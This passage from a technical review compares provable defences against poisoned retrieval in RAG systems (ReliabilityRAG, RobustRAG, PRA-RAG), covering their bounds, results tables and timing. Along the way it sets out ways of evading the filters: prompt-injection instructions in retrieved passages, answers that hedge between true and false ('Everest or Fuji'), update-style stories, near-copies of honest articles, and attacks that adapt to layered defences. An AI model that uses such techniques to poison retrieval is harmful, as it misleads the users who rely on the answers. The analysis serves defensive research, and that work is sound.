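If the poisoned passages have a total weight of w, a pair contains none of them with probability p = (1 − w)². By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a count can stray from its average, the chance that fewer than half of T pairs are clean is at most

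$$e^{-2T(p-1/2)^2}$$

For w = 0.1, roughly the weight of one passage at the top rank, p is 0.81, and with 20 pairs the bound is 2%. But a clean majority is enough only if the inference model is perfect. The theorem for imperfect models requires at least four fifths of the pairs to be clean, and replacing ½ with 0.8 in the formula raises the bound to 99.6%, which guarantees almost nothing.

### Results against RobustRAG

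Shen and colleagues compared their method with the keyword version of RobustRAG. They used the same two kinds of attack as Xiang and colleagues, replacing one retrieved passage with either an instruction or a false text. (*PRA-RAG* (2026), another defence with a provable bound, focuses on false texts.) The table gives GPT-4o-mini's percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions and its score out of 100 on biographies. "First" and "last" are the ranks of the poisoned passage.

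| Task and k | Defence | No attack | Instruction, first | Instruction, last | False text, first | False text, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 10 | RobustRAG | 60 | 58 | 59 | 58 | 59 |
| Natural Questions, 10 | ReliabilityRAG | 66 | 60 | 65 | 64 | 66 |
| Natural Questions, 50 | RobustRAG | 63 | 61 | 63 | 60 | 62 |
| Natural Questions, 50 | ReliabilityRAG | 69 | 61 | 69 | 64 | 68 |
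| Biographies, 10 | RobustRAG | 61 | 60 | 61 | 61 | 65 |
| Biographies, 10 | ReliabilityRAG | 80 | 78 | 79 | 79 | 80 |
| Biographies, 50 | RobustRAG | 66 | 67 | 66 | 67 | 68 |
| Biographies, 50 | ReliabilityRAG | 81 | 76 | 78 | 76 | 81 |

Without an attack, ReliabilityRAG was within a point of the undefended system on Natural Questions at k = 10, while RobustRAG lost six points. ReliabilityRAG's advantage over RobustRAG was largest for biographies, which supports the complaint about lost information. With Mistral-7B, the gap on Natural Questions was wider, at 60% for ReliabilityRAG and 46% for RobustRAG.

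The method is also fairly fast. With Mistral on an Nvidia A100, it took 0.61 seconds per question at k = 10 and 1.32 at k = 50, compared with 0.17 and 0.25 for the undefended system. Generating the separate answers took 0.27 seconds at k = 10 and 0.38 at k = 50, about nine times as long as the contradiction checks. *RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a competing defence, reports much longer times with DeepSeek. ReliabilityRAG and RobustRAG both took 21 seconds at k = 10, but at k = 50 ReliabilityRAG took 43 seconds and RobustRAG 94, because ReliabilityRAG's 20 sampled pairs need fewer calls than RobustRAG's 50 passages.

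### When the attacker reaches the top

The table also shows that ReliabilityRAG's reliance on the ranking makes it more vulnerable to attacks in highly ranked passages. At k = 50, an instruction in the last passage left accuracy on Natural Questions unchanged at 69%, but one in the first passage cut it to 61%, no better than RobustRAG. On TriviaQA, also with 50 passages, ReliabilityRAG scored 60% against RobustRAG's 63% when the false text was in the top passage, and 75% against 64% when the same text was in 25th place.

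The weakness is clearer in the attack success rates. In Chen and colleagues' tests with DeepSeek on RealtimeQA, an attacker's instruction in the first of ten passages succeeded 15% of the time against ReliabilityRAG and 7% against RobustRAG, even though ReliabilityRAG answered more questions correctly (69% versus 64%). When the attacker controlled the top three of 50 passages, the success rates were 50% against ReliabilityRAG and 25% against RobustRAG.

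Shen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and argue that the top of a web search is the hardest place for an attacker to reach. That may be true of Google, but a typical retriever for a company's files ranks passages by how closely they match the question, and an attacker can write a passage to match it, as MONOLOGUE's top-ranked passages showed. Giving more weight to the top ranks would then help the attacker. Shen and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, other signals for use outside web search, such as citation counts for academic papers, or the author's seniority and the date of the last update for company documents.

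### Whether this is still prevention

ReliabilityRAG's stated aim is to pass only uncorrupted passages to the model, which would make it a detection method in Cheng and colleagues' scheme. But it removes passages because they disagree with the largest group, not because they show signs of being false. It is probably best described as detection by majority. Like a vote, it rejects a true passage that is in the minority.

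Correct passages can be excluded even without an attacker. RADAR, which also builds a graph of agreements and contradictions, gave the wrong answer to a question about the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Many passages produced only Maria Ressa's name, and this group displaced the full answer, which also named Dmitry Muratov.

A large group of poisoned passages can do more damage to ReliabilityRAG than to RobustRAG's vote over keywords. Jiao and colleagues planted three or five poisoned passages among ten, both above the one-fifth limit. With GPT-4o on HotpotQA, going from three to five raised attack success from 16% to 46% against ReliabilityRAG, but only from 30% to 33% against RobustRAG. With five, the attack succeeded 30% of the time against the undefended system, so ReliabilityRAG's filter made the attack more effective. This is probably because the five false answers agreed with each other while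 the model abstained on many honest passages. The filter could then keep all the poisoned passages and delete honest ones that the undefended model would have read.

ReliabilityRAG did much better when Shen and colleagues first replaced irrelevant passages with paraphrases of relevant ones. With four of the ten passages poisoned, all ranked lowest, Mistral answered about 52% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly with ReliabilityRAG, compared with 26% with RobustRAG.

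### Answers that contradict nothing

A passage whose answer contradicts no other answer belongs to every largest set, because adding it never creates a conflict. The version without sampling keeps such a passage whatever its rank. An attacker who knows the defence will therefore want a false answer that the inference model classifies as compatible with the true one.

Shen and colleagues also tested a poisoned passage with an instruction to name both the correct and the false answer, as in "Everest or Fuji", which the inference model rarely treats as contradicting "Everest". They used the sampling version with Mistral on RealtimeQA and ranked the poisoned passage first. The passage was selected for 72% of questions, compared with 61% for the ordinary instruction. Accuracy didn't fall (58%, compared with 55% for the ordinary instruction), because Mistral often chose the correct name when it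 read the ambiguous passage alongside unpoisoned ones.

Other ways past the filter might not have that drawback. A passage could lead the model to the true answer when read alone and to a false one when read with others. Shen and colleagues say that their proof doesn't cover this attack, but they consider it less practical because it must eventually produce an answer that differs from the honest ones. That argument isn't very reassuring, since the program checks for contradictions only among the separate answers, not in the final one. RobustRAG with single passages doesn't have this gap, because it never puts two passages in the same prompt.

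Update stories might also get past the contradiction check. If the model reads MONOLOGUE's passage about *Chicago Fire* alone and answers "24 episodes", the inference model should find a contradiction with "23 episodes". If the answer mentions both numbers, the inference model may not find one, and the passage can then discredit the honest ones in the final prompt, as it does in an ordinary system. *PURPOSE* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested update-style passages against three defences that try to resolve conflicts between sources, but not against ReliabilityRAG. These passages had a higher success rate than three earlier attacks in 35 of 45 settings.

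Shen and colleagues tested how much the defence depends on the inference model by flipping the model's verdicts at random. With Mistral on RealtimeQA and k = 10, accuracy under the instruction attack was 65–67% when they flipped 10% of the verdicts and 51–55% when they flipped half. Flipping half makes the verdicts random, yet accuracy was still higher than for the undefended system, which scored 49% with the poisoned passage first and 12% with it last. Some of the protection must therefore come from other parts of the method, perhaps from dropping irrelevant passages and giving the model a smaller set that often excludes the poisoned one by chance. Random flips are also milder than a real attack, in which the errors would all favour the attacker's passage.

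Shen and colleagues suggest running their filter first and then a robust voting method on the passages that remain. Voting would at least keep the remaining passages out of a shared prompt. But the filter and the vote both depend on honest answers outnumbering false ones, so an attack that defeats one may well defeat the other. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) tested three layers of defence together on Natural Questions. They cut the success rate of a standard attack from 79% to 1%, but an attacker who adapted to them succeeded 62% of the time, slightly more than the 56% without any defence.

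## PRA-RAG: finding a majority among embeddings

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG both look for a majority among answers, so the language model must first answer from each passage or sampled pair. In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues look for a majority among the passages' embeddings instead, and the model writes only one answer.

### From eight passages to one vector

The defence retrieves a few more passages than it needs, eight by default. Let n be the number of passages in a group, 3 by default. The method has five steps:

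1. The program lists every possible group of n passages. Eight passages form 56 groups of three.
2. It computes an embedding for each passage and joins the embeddings in each group end to end, in their original order, to make one long vector.
3. It measures the angle between every two of these vectors.
4. Around each vector it draws the smallest ball that contains more than half of all the vectors, which here means 29 of the 56. It chooses the group whose ball is smallest.
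5. It averages the embeddings of the passages in that group and gives the model the average in place of text.

If seven passages name Everest as the highest mountain and one names Fuji, the groups that contain only Everest passages should have similar vectors. The smallest ball should then be around one of those groups.

In the average, each passage p has a weight equal to its similarity to the question Q:

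$$x = \frac{\sum_p \mathrm{Sim}(Q,p)\, e(p)}{\sum_p \mathrm{Sim}(Q,p)}$$

where e(p) is the passage's embedding. This slightly favours the attacker if a poisoned passage gets into the chosen group, because PoisonedRAG's passages resemble the question more closely than most honest ones do.

Anyone who runs an open model can feed it the average directly. Commercial models accept only text, so for GPT-3.5 and GPT-5-mini, Tan and colleagues had Llama 3 8B compute the embeddings and turn the average back into text. They don't explain how this conversion works or how much of the passages' content it preserves.

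### How many poisoned passages it can withstand

One poisoned passage contaminates every group that contains it. The method requires more than half of the groups to be entirely clean:

$$\binom{k-k'}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{k}{n}$$

With k = 8 and n = 3, one poisoned passage leaves 35 clean groups out of 56, so the condition holds. Two poisoned passages leave only 20, so the condition fails. Tan and colleagues describe their default test as 20% poisoning, but they round 20% of eight, which is 1.6, down to one passage, so the actual rate is 12.5%.

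A plain vote over separate answers tolerates more poisoned passages. The table gives the largest number that each condition allows, assuming for the vote that all the clean passages agree.

| Passages retrieved (k) | Plain vote | PRA-RAG, n = 3 | PRA-RAG, n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 1 | not allowed |
| 12 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 20 | 9 | 3 | 2 |

With groups of three, the limit stays below 21% however many passages the system retrieves. Larger groups lower the limit further but sometimes give better answers. With 12 passages, one of them poisoned, moving from groups of three to groups of five raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 52% to 72% but lowered Vicuna-7B's from 51% to 47%.

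The defence can still work when the condition fails. Tan and colleagues tested it with four poisoned passages out of 20, where fewer than half of the groups are clean, and the attack succeeded at most 3% of the time. They also report certified bounds for this test and for three poisoned passages out of 12, although neither case meets their condition for a proof.

### What the theorem bounds

The theorem limits how far an attack can move the chosen vector. Write F(X) for the vector that the program chooses from the clean passages X, and F(X′) for its choice after an attacker has replaced up to k′ of them. Then the angle between the two satisfies

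$$d\big(F(X),F(X')\big) \le 3\hat{R}$$

where R̂ is the radius of a ball around the original choice, large enough to keep a majority of the groups whatever the attacker does. One poisoned passage out of eight can change 21 groups, so this ball has to contain 50 of the 56 to be sure of keeping 29.

The proof compares this ball with the smallest ball that contains a majority of the groups after the attack. Each contains more than half of the same 56 groups, so they share at least one group. The old centre is within R̂ of that shared group. If the new ball's centre could be anywhere, its radius would be at most R̂, because the old ball already contains a majority, and the centre could shift by at most 2R̂. But the program considers only the groups' own vectors as centres, which can double the new ball's radius and raises the limit on the shift to 3R̂. This shortcut comes from *Center Smoothing*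 (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021), a method for certifying neural networks whose outputs are more complex than a single label.

An operator can calculate this bound for a live question, unlike RobustRAG's certificates, because it requires only the retrieved passages and a guess at k′.

However, the bounds are very loose. In tests with one poisoned passage, they ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians (48° to 134°). For Mistral on Natural Questions under PoisonedRAG, the bound was 1.23 radians, about 70°. For scale, two vectors at 90° have a cosine similarity of zero, while two passages that differ only in naming Everest or Fuji might have a similarity of 0.95, or 18°. A shift far smaller than the bound could therefore change the answer.

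The theorem bounds the angle between the joined vectors of the two chosen groups. The model receives weighted averages instead, and the paper doesn't prove that the same limit applies to them. The theorem also doesn't address whether the answer is correct, so it gives no certified accuracy.

Tan and colleagues also present the bound as a reliable indicator of robustness, with lower values meaning fewer successful attacks, but their results across models don't support this. On HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG never succeeded against Vicuna, whose bound was 1.87 radians, but it succeeded 9% of the time against Qwen3-8B, whose bound was 0.95. The two bounds may not be comparable because each model has its own embeddings, but an operator choosing between models by their bounds would be misled.

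### Whether poisoned groups stand apart

According to the paper's main text, the method relies only on the count of clean groups and doesn't assume strict geometric separability between clean and poisoned passages. But an appendix does assume separability, with most of the clean groups inside some ball and every group with a poisoned passage outside it by some margin. According to the same appendix, no method of this kind can guarantee a clean choice without a margin.

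Both statements can be true. The bound on the shift depends only on the count, but the claim that matters for the answer, that the program chooses a clean group, depends on the margin. When 21 of the 56 groups contain the poisoned passage, a ball of 29 groups must include at least eight clean ones, but the group at its centre could still be poisoned. The fixed order of the passages may even help an attacker, because a poisoned passage at the top rank fills the first third of the vector in all 21 of its groups, which makes those groups more alike.

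An altered copy of an honest article, which could exploit a duplicate filter, might also remove the margin. Its embedding would be nearly the same as the original's, so the program would have little basis for choosing between them. The certified bound could still look excellent, because it is small whenever the vectors are close together. Tan and colleagues don't test an attack designed to remove the margin.

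Existing attacks do seem to leave a margin between the embeddings of poisoned and honest passages. Tan and colleagues plot the groups for their own test, and those with poisoned passages are clearly shifted. Jiao and colleagues found that poisoned passages were closer to each other than to honest ones in 896 of 900 cases, across three attacks and three benchmarks. But that measurement requires several poisoned passages per question, whereas PRA-RAG's main tests have one. Also, none of the three attacks tried to imitate the embeddings of honest passages.

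Another experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests that the program fairly often chooses a group containing the poisoned passage. They tested a version that gives the model the text of the chosen passages instead of the average. With Mistral on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 9% of the time against this version and 1% against the standard one, although both choose groups the same way. Undefended Mistral gave the attacker's answer to 46% of the questions. If the poisoned passage was about as persuasive among three passages as among eight, it was in the chosen group for roughly one question in five. Three of the eight passages picked at random would include it 38% of the time.

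The selection helps, but much of the protection seems to come from the averaging. Blending three passages into one vector probably blurs the false claim, but may also blur true details.

### Accuracy and attack success

Tan and colleagues compared PRA-RAG with the keyword version of RobustRAG under the PoisonedRAG attack, with one of eight passages poisoned. GPT-4o judged the answers. Each cell gives accuracy under attack, then attack success.

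| Model and benchmark | No defence | RobustRAG | PRA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 26% / 46% | 66% / 9% | 62% / 1% |
| Mistral-7B, MS MARCO | 33% / 18% | 66% / 12% | 63% / 1% |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 17% / 48% | 56% / 24% | 37% / 3% |
| Vicuna-7B, Natural Questions | 31% / 45% | 40% / 8% | 49% / 1% |
| Vicuna-7B, MS MARCO | 35% / 33% | 40% / 7% | 68% / 1% |
| Vicuna-7B, HotpotQA | 23% / 43% | 31% / 10% | 49% / 0% |

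PRA-RAG has a lower attack success rate than RobustRAG in every row, but with Mistral it was less accurate on all three benchmarks. The accuracy gap is widest on HotpotQA, where 60% of PRA-RAG's responses gave neither the correct answer nor the attacker's. It isn't clear how much of this is due to the attack, because the paper gives PRA-RAG's accuracy without an attack as 49% in one table and 38% in another.

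With Vicuna, PRA-RAG did better than RobustRAG on both measures, partly because RobustRAG worked poorly with this model even without an attack. RobustRAG cut Vicuna's accuracy on Natural Questions from 67% to 48%, while PRA-RAG cut it to 53%. RAGForensics, a detection method that asks a language model to judge the passages, was more accurate than PRA-RAG on all three benchmarks with Vicuna, and the attack succeeded against it 3–6% of the time.

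The paper reports PRA-RAG's results with GPT-5-mini without a comparison. Under PoisonedRAG, accuracy was 55% on Natural Questions, 59% on MS MARCO and 43% on HotpotQA, and attack success was 4%, 0% and 9% respectively. Without an attack, GPT-5-mini answered 51% of the Natural Questions correctly, while Mistral, a much weaker model, answered 60% correctly with the same defence. GPT-5-mini receives only what Llama 3 recovers from the average, which may explain why it did no better than Mistral.

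Independent comparisons would help. *RAGSentinel* (2026) describes a later defence based on geometric agreement and compares it with five baselines, including RobustRAG but not PRA-RAG.

### Six seconds against 27

PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question with Mistral and eight passages, and RobustRAG took 26–27. Xiang and colleagues had measured at most 1.68 seconds for RobustRAG on short answers, with the same model and ten passages. Both teams used Nvidia A100 processors, so the hardware doesn't explain the sixteenfold difference between the two RobustRAG measurements.

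Tan and colleagues may have run RobustRAG's calls one after another instead of in parallel, but that would explain only part of the 27 seconds. RobustRAG makes nine calls for eight passages, so each call would have taken an average of 3 seconds. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, the undefended system read ten passages and answered in under half a second. Nine calls of that length would take only about 4 seconds in sequence. Each call must also have been much slower in Tan and colleagues' tests, perhaps because the model wrote longer answers or the software was less efficient. Their paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

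PRA-RAG also seems slower than it needs to be. Apart from generating one answer, it needs the embeddings of eight passages and 1,540 angles, which a graphics processor can calculate in milliseconds. Yet with 12 passages, the time rose from 19 seconds for groups of three to 126 seconds for groups of five, as the number of groups grew from 220 to 792. The published algorithm recomputes a passage's embedding for every group that contains it and processes the angles one at a time. A better program could avoid most of this work. PRA-RAG needs fewer model calls than RobustRAG, but its fourfold speed advantage depends more on how the two were programmed than on the methods themselves.

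When there are more than 200 groups, Tan and colleagues sample 200 at random. This cut the time from 126 seconds to 12 and changed the reported bounds by no more than about 3% in most cases, but it also removes the guarantee. They prove that the radius from a sample is unlikely to be larger than the true one. A safe upper bound requires proof that it is unlikely to be smaller, because a radius that is too small makes the certified shift too small as well. They acknowledge that they can't prove this without further assumptions, and rely instead on separability and their measurements.
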